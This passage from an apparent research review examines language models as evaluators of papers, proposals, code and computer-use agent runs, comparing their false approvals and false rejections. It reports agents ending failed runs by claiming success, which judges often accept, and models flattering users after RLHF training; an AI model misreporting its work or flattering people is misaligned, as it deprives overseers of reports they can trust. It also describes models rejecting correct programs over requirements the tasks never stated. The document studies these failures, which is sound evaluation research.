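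All these scores come from altered papers, so they don't show how often the models raise false alarms. In about 61% of the papers, none of the passages GPT 5 flagged concerned the planted error. Some of those passages may contain real mistakes that the conference's reviewers missed. Human experts confirmed most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker reported in published papers, although that checker had different instructions. To find out how much of GPT 5's longer list is valid, researchers could run the models on the original versions of the same papers and have experts check a sample of the complaints.

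The filter kept only errors that a strong model had already missed, so the 39.1% also doesn't estimate how many errors GPT 5 would catch in ordinary papers. At the filtering stage, GPT 5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors it had written, or 53%, and Gemini found 47% of its own, though both were told that an error was there and that it broke a claim. In the main test, GPT 5 found 30.9% of the errors it had written and previously missed. The main test's looser scoring may explain some of this. Chance variation between runs is another likely reason, and it makes a single review a rather unreliable measure of what a model can find.

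### ProReviewer: a reviewer that keeps notes

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built a system that reads a paper section by section, updating a log of claims to verify, open questions and observations as it goes. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite a log entry. They trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to work this way and compared it with other review systems, including several that ran on a model with 397 billion parameters.

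The error-detection test used 115 papers from a collection by Dycke and Gurevych. Each paper has three altered versions. One exaggerates a finding beyond its evidence, another changes a result so that it contradicts the conclusion, and the third changes a conclusion so that it no longer follows from the result. The systems wrote ordinary reviews, and GPT-5.4 nano judged whether any listed weakness identified the error.

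ProReviewer detected 27% of the errors. The next best system, the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2 running on the larger model, detected 21%. Nearly all of the difference comes from exaggerated findings, of which ProReviewer caught 24% and AI-Scientist-v2 caught 9%. On altered results the two systems scored 29% and 26%, and on altered conclusions both scored 27%. ProReviewer also recorded some errors in its log but left them out of the review, and these counted as misses.

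A vague complaint is also most likely to earn credit when the planted error is an exaggerated finding. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, its positive verdicts were right 88% of the time. The mistakes occurred when a weakness listed in the review was related to the altered claim but did not identify what was wrong with it. For example, the judge could count a request to discuss generalisability as the objection that the experiments do not support a claim about several domains. A reviewer that asks every author to tone down their claims could earn credit this way.

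Fang and colleagues could have measured this effect, since the collection includes the original version of each paper, but they tested the systems only on the altered ones. If the systems had also reviewed the originals, and the same judge had looked for the same complaints, the results would have shown how often each system "detected" an error that wasn't there. ProReviewer's lead would be much more convincing if its false-alarm rate were no higher than AI-Scientist-v2's.

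A separate audit offers some evidence about unfounded criticism. Two experts checked 120 strengths and weaknesses from ProReviewer's reviews of ordinary papers. For 84.2% of them, the cited log entries supported the point and described the paper accurately. Most failures came from misread tables or interpretations that the paper did not contain. The audit did not cover the other systems, so it cannot show whether ProReviewer, in finding more errors, also makes more unfounded complaints than they do.

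The same experiments show that a system can give realistic scores and still miss most planted errors. CycleReviewer, which was trained on human reviews, gave scores that differed from the human average by about 1.4 points, compared with about 1.5 for AI-Scientist-v2, but it detected only 2% of the planted errors. Human ratings of the test papers averaged 5.3, so a system can stay fairly close to those ratings by giving most papers a middling score, even without understanding the papers.

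### Telling the model what kind of flaw to look for

A 2025 experiment measured scores and error detection, and compared the models with people. Specialists in philosophy, sociology, education and psychology chose 40 well-regarded Chinese journal papers and made two flawed versions of each, one with a scientific flaw, such as a missing robustness test or an unsound argument, and one with a logical flaw, such as policy recommendations unrelated to the findings. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao-1.6 and 24 doctoral candidates scored every version out of 100. The candidates did not know which version they had.

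The first prompt asked broadly for an evaluation of content, form and originality. The doctoral candidates gave the original papers clearly higher scores than either flawed version, but none of the three models' scores differed significantly between versions. This comparison accounts for false alarms, because a model that marked every paper harshly would give the originals low scores too. The models may still have noticed some errors, since their scores for the same paper varied considerably between two attempts, which could hide a small difference among 40 papers.

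When the researchers asked the models to evaluate the flawed versions again and look closely for the kind of flaw that the specialists had planted, the models noticed more flaws. DeepSeek went from noticing none of the logical flaws to at least partly noticing 30%, and GPT-4.1 went from none to 15%. People still found considerably more of both the logical and the scientific flaws. DeepSeek and Doubao lowered their scores for the scientifically flawed papers, but Doubao raised its scores for the logically flawed ones by about 1.5 points.

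As in *Tampered ML*, the models received a hint that was always right, and an editor with a new manuscript could not give them one. Asking the models to evaluate the paper again may also have suggested that their first answer was wrong. The comparison of broad and targeted prompts used only flawed papers, so the scores could be lower because the models were stricter overall, and the original papers might have lost just as many points.

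A small follow-up test in the same experiment suggests that false alarms are a danger. When the researchers showed the models a single flawed argument next to the original, the models identified the error but also criticised the original at length for simplification and ambiguity. When the argument appeared in context and the flaw was less obvious, the models preferred the flawed version.

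## Judging code, answers and computer tasks: lenient and harsh evaluators

Most language models were lenient in two studies, one of feedback to students and one of computer tasks. In a study of code review, models were harsh, approving few faulty programs but also rejecting many correct ones. GPT-4o took part in all three studies, so the choice of model can't be the only reason for the difference. The code review result counts against the idea that models approve flawed research because they approve most of what they read.

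### Feedback on students' programs

Jain and colleagues studied 366 faulty programs that high-school students wrote for 69 Python assignments. Six language models commented on the programs, and experts labelled the comments. The published counts add up to 5,973 comments, of which 453 were invalid: 362 made a wrong suggestion, and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. Fourteen models then judged the comments without an answer key.

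The usual result was a recall above 96% on valid comments and below 25% on invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments but approving only 83.8% of the valid ones. It may simply have had a stricter threshold. Its recalls give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45, while a judge with recalls of exactly 96% and 25% would have a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21, so the two would be about equally good at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

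Gemini's stricter threshold would nearly double the total number of mistakes on this pool, because valid comments outnumber invalid ones by twelve to one. The judge that approves 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would make about 340 false approvals and 221 false rejections, while Gemini would make about 211 and 894.

Jain and colleagues used the judges to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid, and the imbalance affects these estimates too. The estimates were usually too high, but the largest error was an underestimate. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. A judge that approved every comment would have overestimated this share by only 7.2 points. Jain and colleagues correct such estimates by letting a minority of judges veto an approval or by modelling each judge's error rates.

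### Computer tasks that look finished

*OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites, phones and desktop computers. Each judge read the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people independently labelled every run, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. Of the 1,019 runs, 440 succeeded and 579 failed.

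Of the 27 judges, 23 had a higher false-approval rate than false-rejection rate. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 54% of the failed runs and rejected almost none of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, was nearly balanced, with rates of 11% and 9%. GPT-5.2 was harsher, approving 8% of the failed runs and rejecting 27% of the successful ones.

According to the paper, every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply about 45 false approvals of all kinds and 119 false rejections. The claim does fit the lenient judges, who are the majority, and it may apply only to the seven judges whose errors the paper breaks down in detail.

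Nine of these models also judged the research proposals in SoundnessBench. The table shows their error rates, in percent, on those proposals under the standard prompt and on computer tasks.

| Model | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected | Failed tasks approved | Successful tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 1.1 | 31.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3 | 1.9 | 20.2 | 3.4 |
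| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4 | 7.5 | 29.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4 | 9.4 | 33.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 | 23.4 | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.7 |

All nine models were much better at judging computer tasks than proposals. Their d′ ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 on the tasks and from 0.7 to 1.3 on the proposals, and their thresholds were closer to neutral on the tasks. Much of the leniency towards proposals may therefore come from how hard proposals are to judge, although the two prompts also differ. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had the strictest thresholds on both kinds of work, so a model's strictness on one partly carries over to the other. The other seven models' thresholds rank rather differently on the two.

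Results on a harder subset of 284 runs fit the idea that uncertainty makes a lenient judge more lenient and a strict judge stricter. The subset consists mostly of runs on which the annotators initially disagreed, including failures that looked like successes and successes reached by a roundabout path. GPT-4o approved 83% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes, while GPT-5.2 approved 23% of the failures and rejected 70% of the successes. Neither model could tell failures from successes much better than chance (d′ was 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2), and each mostly gave its usual verdict.

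*OSReward* attributes the leniency to the agent's own account. An agent often ends a failed run by saying it has finished, and the judge accepts this claim even though its prompt warns that the record may wrongly claim success. As evidence, the paper reports that removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5–7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness (6–9%).

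This comparison is uneven, because one test removed all the text and the other removed only some images. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text helped the judges overall. Removing the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Most of the useful information was apparently in the agent's actions, and the effect of its claims remains unclear. Deleting only the closing announcement and counting the false approvals again would be a more direct test.

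### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen took their pairs of correct and faulty programs from three collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with more than 700 tasks in all. Typical faults were a missing step, a wrong operator or a misused variable. Five models judged the programs without running them or seeing any tests.

The researchers compared three prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a verdict of "yes" or "no". The explain prompt asks for the verdict and then a short reason. The full prompt asks for the verdict and then, if it is "no", for an explanation that points to particular lines and for a corrected program.

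Each cell below gives the percentage under the direct, explain and full prompts, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code approved | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 3.7 → 0.0 → near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 → 5.4 |
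| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 10.3 → 11.1 → 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 3.6 → 0.4 → 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 5.3 → 7.1 → 4.3 |

Even with the direct prompt, which doesn't include an instruction to be strict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in these two collections. Results on QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks, were less one-sided. With the direct prompt, Mistral was equally unreliable on correct and faulty programs there, rejecting 40% of the former and approving 40% of the latter.

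The full prompt raised the false-rejection rate of all five models on all three collections. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it made 184 false rejections and 19 false approvals under the direct prompt. The full prompt eliminated nearly all the false approvals but increased the false rejections to 451, so GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 14 more correct programs for each additional faulty one it caught. In SoundnessBench, the aggressive prompt led the average model to reject about 1.4 more sound proposals for each additional flawed one it caught.

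For some models, the full prompt clearly moved the threshold but barely changed discrimination. On MBPP, Gemini's d′ was 1.66 under the direct prompt and 1.69 under the full one, and Claude's was 1.29 under both. GPT-4o approved too few faulty programs under the full prompt for a reliable d′. The explain prompt's effects were less consistent than the full prompt's. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient.

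In the full prompt, the verdict comes first, and GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so it had already rejected the program before it explained anything. The request for an explanation and a repair must therefore have changed the verdict, rather than the process of writing them. The full prompt asks for this extra work only after a "no", which may make "no" look like the expected answer. That can't be the whole reason, because the explain prompt asks for a reason either way and still more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found the opposite effect when the repair was already finished and concerned a different problem.

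Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections:

| Stated reason | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as using "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
| The program does not do what the task asks, because the model misread the task | 11.7% |
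| All other reasons | 12.8% |

Complaints about style or speed were rare. In the largest group, the models often labeled an algorithm wrong without naming an input that would make it fail. The models gave these reasons after their verdicts, so the reasons may be justifications and don't establish what led to the rejections.

Some of the false rejections may also be defensible. A program counts as "correct" here if it is the collection's own reference solution, but a short requirement can omit details that are specified only in the tests. All five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval under the direct prompt, possibly because MBPP's requirements are vaguer or its code is harder. Still, it's unlikely that 88% of MBPP's reference solutions fail a fair reading of their tasks, and GPT-4o itself accepted 64% of them when asked for only a yes or no.

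The models are also fairly old. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the rates may be lower for current code reviewers.

### Judging with the correct answer in view

A judge that has the correct answer only needs to compare it with the answer under review. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged the same 600 answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

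Every design was right at least 92.7% of the time. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% of errors with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The published totals imply that the long prompt led to both fewer false approvals and more false rejections.

| Prompt | False approvals | False rejections | Errors in 12,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 406 |
| Short, with four examples | 283 | 103 | 386 |
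| Long, with fourteen examples | 249 | 226 | 475 |

Compared with the minimal prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 false approvals but added 150 false rejections. About 97 of the added rejections came from two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (from about 4 to 54) and GPT-5.6 Terra (from 9 to 56), and neither made fewer false approvals. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved slightly. Its false approvals fell from 74 to 61, and it still made only 2 false rejections. Almost all of its errors were false approvals under every prompt, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers. Reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy or leniency.

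The new rejections may come from a rule in the long prompt that a single critical error makes the whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge following this rule could reject an answer that has the right result but a mistake in the working. The study might then count this as a false rejection even if the judge was right, because it treated any verdict shared by at least 90% of the designs as correct. People decided only the 47 answers with less agreement.

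Worked examples in a prompt can shift a judge's threshold for approval even when the rules stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tested this on a model's answers to questions about short videos. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did not see the videos. It read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many of those verdicts were approvals.

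Two human annotators evaluated 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, for comparison with the judge. Another language model settled the annotators' disagreements. The judge evaluated the same answers in every condition, so only the examples could have changed its verdicts.

| Approvals among the four examples | NExT-QA: approved by the judge (humans: 56.5%) | False approvals / false rejections | MSVD-QA: approved by the judge (humans: 63.5%) | False approvals / false rejections |
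|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

When three of the examples were approvals, the judge's approval rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the annotators' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With three rejections, its rate was within 1.5 points of theirs. On NExT-QA, the judge's d′, a measure of how well it told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.84 when most examples were approvals and between 0.43 and 0.94 with the other sets of examples, so there is no sign that the lenient judge was better or worse at recognising a wrong answer.

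The researchers suggest that the judge already leans towards approval, so examples of approval make it more lenient while examples of rejection only offset the lean. Their figures don't support this very well. When given two examples of each, the judge was on average half a point stricter than the annotators, and its two kinds of error were about equally common.

The asymmetry also needs more evidence, because only one set of examples leaned each way. The set with three approvals had a different mix of question types, although the judge also favoured approval when its only example was an approval. A set with more than three rejections for each approval might still make the judge harsh.

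### What could explain the opposite directions

| Task | Meaning of an approval | Correct answer supplied? | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on faulty programs | The comment is valid | No | False approval |
| Computer tasks | The agent completed the task | No | False approval, except for a few models |
| Code review | The program meets its requirement | No | False rejection |
| Exam answers | The answer is correct | Yes | False approval with a minimal prompt, about even with a long one |
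| Answers about videos | The answer matches the reference | Yes | False approval if most examples are approvals, otherwise about even |

The choice of model affects how lenient or harsh an evaluator is, but it can't explain why evaluators are lenient on some tasks and harsh on others. GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the flawed research proposals and 31% of the failed computer tasks, but only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs under the direct prompt. Its false-rejection rates were 1.1%, 3.2% and 26.2%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B rejected most of the correct programs, but when its examples were balanced, it approved about as many video answers as people did.

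A missing answer key doesn't explain the reversal either, because the judges had none in the two most lenient studies or in the harsh one. Supplying the correct answer seems to reduce errors for strong models, but Llama-3.1-8B still misjudged about a third of the video answers when it had both the correct answer and balanced examples.

GPT-4o's results on code show that prompts matter a great deal. But its false rejections far outnumbered its false approvals even when the prompt asked a plain yes-or-no question, so something about the task must also contribute to its harshness.

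One possible explanation is the standard that the work has to meet. A program is wrong if it fails on a single valid input, so a reviewer who suspects one failure has a reason to reject it. A research plan can have several gaps and still be sound, and GPT-5.4 approved the private steering method after calling its gaps moderate. This explanation fits the results from the long exam prompt, which made one critical error decisive and under which two models became much harsher. It fits computer tasks less well, because most judges were lenient there even though an unfinished task is a failure however much of it the agent completed.

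Another possible explanation is that evaluators are more lenient when the work includes an argument in its own favour. An agent's record may end with a claim of success, and a research proposal presents its design as a good one, while a program alone contains no such argument. However, Chen and colleagues found that a detailed account of how an assistant had checked its restaurant recommendations made judges stricter. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing GPT-4o the same programs with and without a programmer's note explaining why they work.

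The results on student feedback and on code review may come from a single tendency, a readiness to believe that code is faulty. The comments that Jain and colleagues collected were mostly criticisms of programs, so a judge that approved a wrong comment was often agreeing that a program had a fault it did not have. A model that rejects a correct program makes much the same mistake. The same tendency would therefore count as leniency in the feedback study and harshness in the code review study. Neither paper tested this. A simple test would be to add false criticisms to correct programs and check whether the models that reject the most correct code also approve the most false criticism. Even if they did, this would not explain the leniency towards computer tasks and research proposals, where a judge that approves bad work has overlooked a fault or excused it.

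## Why models approve flawed work

A model that approves a flawed proposal may have missed the flaw, or it may have listed the flaw among its concerns but treated it as minor. Telling the model what to look for might help in the first case, but in the second it needs to judge the flaw's seriousness more accurately.

Ho and colleagues tested several explanations for the false approvals in their benchmark. Their results rule out complete inattention, at least in GPT-5.4, and make small model size, instruction tuning and memorised papers less likely explanations. The wording of the standard prompt, reliance on surface features, and a scientific literature made up mostly of successes remain possible causes.

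### Gross mismatches and missing information

GPT-5.4's approvals must have depended at least partly on what the proposals said. To test whether a model would approve anything that looked like a research plan, Ho and colleagues took 100 high-soundness proposals and replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different domain, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A plan to remove noise from speech, for example, might be tested on house prices. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the original proposals and only one of the altered ones.

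The result is weak evidence of how models handle subtler flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on more than half of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, where the planted faults were much smaller. GPT-5.4 was also the model least likely to approve flawed proposals under the standard prompt, so LLaMA-3.3-70B, the most lenient, might miss even a gross mismatch.

Ho and colleagues report only the verdicts in this test, so GPT-5.4 may have rejected some altered plans for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies how judges check documents against incomplete records. It scores each finding by the reason the judge gives, because a judge can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. Another useful control would replace each dataset with an equally suitable one, which should leave approvals near 77%.

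Some flaws may be impossible to find because the proposal leaves out the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without access to the source material. On one collection, the best judge without the sources had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, and the worst judge with them had 77.5%. The average model in SoundnessBench has a similar balanced accuracy to the former, 58.9% under the standard prompt. But the twelve researchers reached about 75% against the ICLR labels on their 327 proposals, using the same short texts as the models. Missing information also doesn't explain why models err toward approval, since a judge that lacks information could just as easily reject.

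### What the models wrote about MUTUD and FreeLM

MUTUD and FreeLM, the two flawed proposals described earlier, illustrate both ways that models approve bad work. MUTUD is meant to save computation, but its plan does not measure the savings. FreeLM trains on data from its own tests. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved both plans, and Ho and colleagues published the models' written justifications.

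| | MUTUD: computation not measured | FreeLM: training data overlaps with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | Names the gap and calls it important | Says the plan does not clearly discuss preventing contamination, but misses the actual overlap |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Names the gap, then suggests that the plan may cover it implicitly | Misses the overlap and questions only the difference in model size |
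| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Does not mention the gap | Does not mention the overlap |

GPT-5.4 and Opus identified MUTUD's gap but gave it too little weight. GPT-5.4 also flagged that the plan had few ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) and no comparison with other ways of handling a missing input. It weighed these weaknesses against the plan's three tasks, standard metrics and baseline with the same number of parameters, and judged the plan much stronger than a weak or flawed submission.

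The models approved FreeLM mostly because they missed its flaw. Opus described the experiment that reveals the overlap as strong, and Gemini praised it as a rigorous test of generalisation. Neither concluded that the main model must have trained on the datasets this experiment removes.

Ho and colleagues hypothesize that models give more weight to familiar benchmarks, baselines and ablations than to gaps in the test of the central claim. This explanation fits MUTUD better than FreeLM. But giving every gap more weight would not solve the problem. The private steering method was a sound proposal, yet GPT-5.4's main concern was also about its central claim, the promised privacy guarantee. A model that rejected MUTUD for its missing measurements might reject the privacy method too, unless it could work out which details the full study was likely to supply.

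Two examples can't show how often each failure occurs. One could compare the justification for every false approval with the reviewers' criticisms and record whether the model missed the flaw, excused it or called it minor. The same count on sound proposals would show whether models raise equally serious concerns about them. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, defines separate measures for finding flaws and for putting the major ones first, which would suit this purpose. The justifications are imperfect evidence because, although the models had to write them before giving a verdict, a reasoning model such as GPT-5.4 may have reached its verdict before it started writing.

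LLM reviews of finished papers suggest that models can often name methodological gaps. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that LLM reviews criticized weak comparison with baselines especially often. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared human reviews with those by Gemma, a Google model. Gemma's reviews focused more on procedure and less on a paper's contribution, scientific positioning, significance and limitations. The rate of these broader criticisms was 0.379 for Gemma and 0.451 for people. Some of them concern importance rather than soundness, so the difference does not show that Gemma misses more fatal flaws.

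Models may also miss some flaws they are able to find because they weren't asked to look for them. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and Shah (2023) in which models found flaws poorly when writing a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

### Can a model contain a better judgement than its verdict?

A model might also detect a flaw internally without mentioning it or letting it affect the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for this lost information using LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

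The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a model's internal activations. It was right 84.6% of the time, partly because surface features such as length predict the right answer on this benchmark. The probe was still right 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of nine such features, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect.

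However, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores on the two tasks closest to proposal screening, in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Each task had only 80 human-scored answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Mukherjee and Sitaram also warn that finding information in the activations does not prove that the judge used it.

Someone could run the same test on open models such as Qwen3.5, training a probe on some of the labelled proposals and testing it on the rest. The comparison should hold the approval rate fixed, because otherwise the probe could beat the model just by having a stricter threshold, without being better at telling sound work from flawed work.

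### The wording of the standard prompt

The standard prompt may cause some false approvals because its descriptions of the two verdicts don't quite fit a middling plan, such as one with a clear hypothesis, ordinary baselines and one serious gap. Many of the benchmark's flawed proposals are probably middling, since the typical one received mostly "fair" scores for soundness.

GPT-5.4's justifications fit this explanation. It approved FreeLM, MUTUD and the private steering method after comparing each with a much worse imaginary plan. Ho and colleagues also suspect that models take "high" to mean only that a plan is not fundamentally flawed.

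Evaluators can be strict even with only two options. The twelve researchers also had to choose between "sound" and "unsound", and they approved only 26% of the proposals they judged. They may have had different definitions of the two verdicts, so the prompt's wording could still have made the models more lenient. But the wording alone cannot explain why LLaMA approved 98% of the flawed proposals and GPT-5.4 only 35% under the same prompt. An agent that searched the literature and then scored proposals from 0 to 10 was lenient without a forced choice, giving every proposal in the comparison a score high enough to pass a cut-off of 6.

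A direct test would keep the reviewer's role and the output format and change only the definitions. One version could define "low" as any plan that would leave a central claim untested or unfairly tested, and "high" as every other plan, so that each middling plan would fit one label. Another version could use ICLR's four grades. If the present wording causes the false approvals, models using those grades should rate most flawed proposals "fair" and most sound ones "good". If they rate the flawed ones "good" as well, the leniency has another cause. Both versions should also be run on the sound proposals, to check whether the new wording only makes the models stricter with every proposal.

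Several wordings would be needed, because their effects can depend on the task. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions with yes-or-no versions. For finding contract clauses that cap liability, the yes-or-no version cut wrong positive answers from 555 to 118 out of 623, but missed 43 of the 623 real examples. For recognising definitions, it cut wrong positive answers only from 593 to 564 out of 646.

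### Memorised papers

ICLR papers and their reviews are public, so models may have seen some of them in training. Ho and colleagues point out that memorised reviews should make flawed papers easier to reject, so they cannot easily explain false approvals. A model that has memorised only the paper could be more likely to approve it, because authors present their own work as successful.

Ho and colleagues tested this in two ways. They looked only at proposals from ICLR 2026, using models whose documented training data ended before September 2025. They also masked method names and other phrases that might identify a paper. All these figures are averages under the standard prompt.

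| Proposals | Flawed approved | Sound approved |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| ICLR 2026 only | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| Full benchmark, names masked | 75.0% | 91.4% |

Memorisation is unlikely to be a major cause of the leniency. If it were, models should approve fewer flawed papers when they are less likely to have seen or recognised them, but they approved slightly more in both tests.

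Neither test is conclusive. The 2026 comparison is supposed to cover only models with early cut-offs, but its full-benchmark figures match the averages for all models elsewhere in the paper, so it may compare different groups of models. Masking names leaves the datasets and experiments intact, and a distinctive combination of these could still identify a paper.

### Length and other surface features

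Models might also approve proposals because they are long or list many experiments. Ho and colleagues compared the models with simple rules that count such features. A rule based on the number of experiments rejected 64.4% of the flawed proposals and approved 52.3% of the sound ones, and one based on the number of stated risks rejected 57.4% and approved 51.8%. Because these rules rejected many sound proposals while the models approved many flawed ones, Ho and colleagues conclude that surface features alone are unlikely to explain the bias.

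The different error pattern is weak evidence because it depends on each rule's cut-off. Ho and colleagues put the cut-offs halfway between the averages for sound and flawed proposals, which tends to balance the two kinds of error. Their length rule has a d′ of about 0.55. With the same d′ and a more lenient cut-off, it would approve 74% of the flawed proposals and about 88% of the sound ones, compared with 74% and 92% for the average model. A model that judged mainly by length, with a lenient cut-off, could therefore produce almost the same errors.

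The quality of the original paper's presentation has no consistent effect on approval. Models approved 71.4% of the flawed proposals from poorly presented papers, 81.0% of those from the middle group and 76.7% of those from well-presented papers. These figures don't settle whether length matters, because a clearly presented paper can yield a short proposal. A better test would be to lengthen or shorten a proposal without changing its design and see whether the verdict changes.

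Surface cues can change judges' scores in other settings. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added cues such as a claim that most reviewers liked the answer, a more prestigious source or an academic-looking citation. In three open models, they found the change in activations that accompanied the biased scores. Adding this change to the activations for an answer without cues reproduced the bias, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with cues restored the normal score. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

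This is causal evidence about the cues Xu and colleagues tested, but they did not test whether judges overlook methodological flaws. Several of their cues, such as reviewers' votes and the author's identity, are absent from the research proposals. The same method could test pairs of plans that differ only in length or in how many well-known datasets they mention.

### Are larger models less lenient?

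Ho and colleagues ran six Qwen3.5 models of different sizes under the standard prompt. The 2B model (2 billion parameters) rejected 31.0% of flawed proposals, while the 35B model rejected 19.2%. The table below adds d′ and c, calculated from the published recalls, for the four sizes with exact figures.

| Model size | Flawed rejected | Sound approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.0% | 71.8% | 0.08 | −0.54 |
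| 27B | 23.6% | 92.5% | 0.72 | −1.08 |
| 35B | 19.2% | 92.8% | 0.59 | −1.17 |
| 122B | 26.6% | 90.6% | 0.69 | −0.97 |

The 2B model rejected more flawed proposals than the others, but it could hardly tell them from sound ones. It approved 71.8% of the sound proposals and 69.0% of the flawed ones. The larger models discriminated better but had more lenient thresholds. The trend towards leniency did not continue to the 122B model, which rejected more flawed proposals than the 27B and 35B models.

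Small size is therefore not the main cause in this family, though the results don't show that models become steadily more lenient with scale. Other judging biases seem to shrink in more capable models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a small Qwen model's verdicts but only 12–15% of larger MiniMax models' verdicts. The study reports this as an association, since the models differ in more than capability.

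### Instruction tuning and the reward for agreement

A base model has only been trained to predict text. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. If people prefer encouraging answers, this training could make a model less likely to criticise.

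Some evidence suggests that training on human ratings also encourages models to agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a proposed mechanism. If answers that agree with the user already tend to receive higher rewards, the reward model can learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and further training then strengthens the tendency to agree.

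The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of it is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. The evidence is also about models agreeing with an opinion the user has stated, whereas the standard prompt contains none. Raters may prefer encouraging reviews too, but that would need a separate test.

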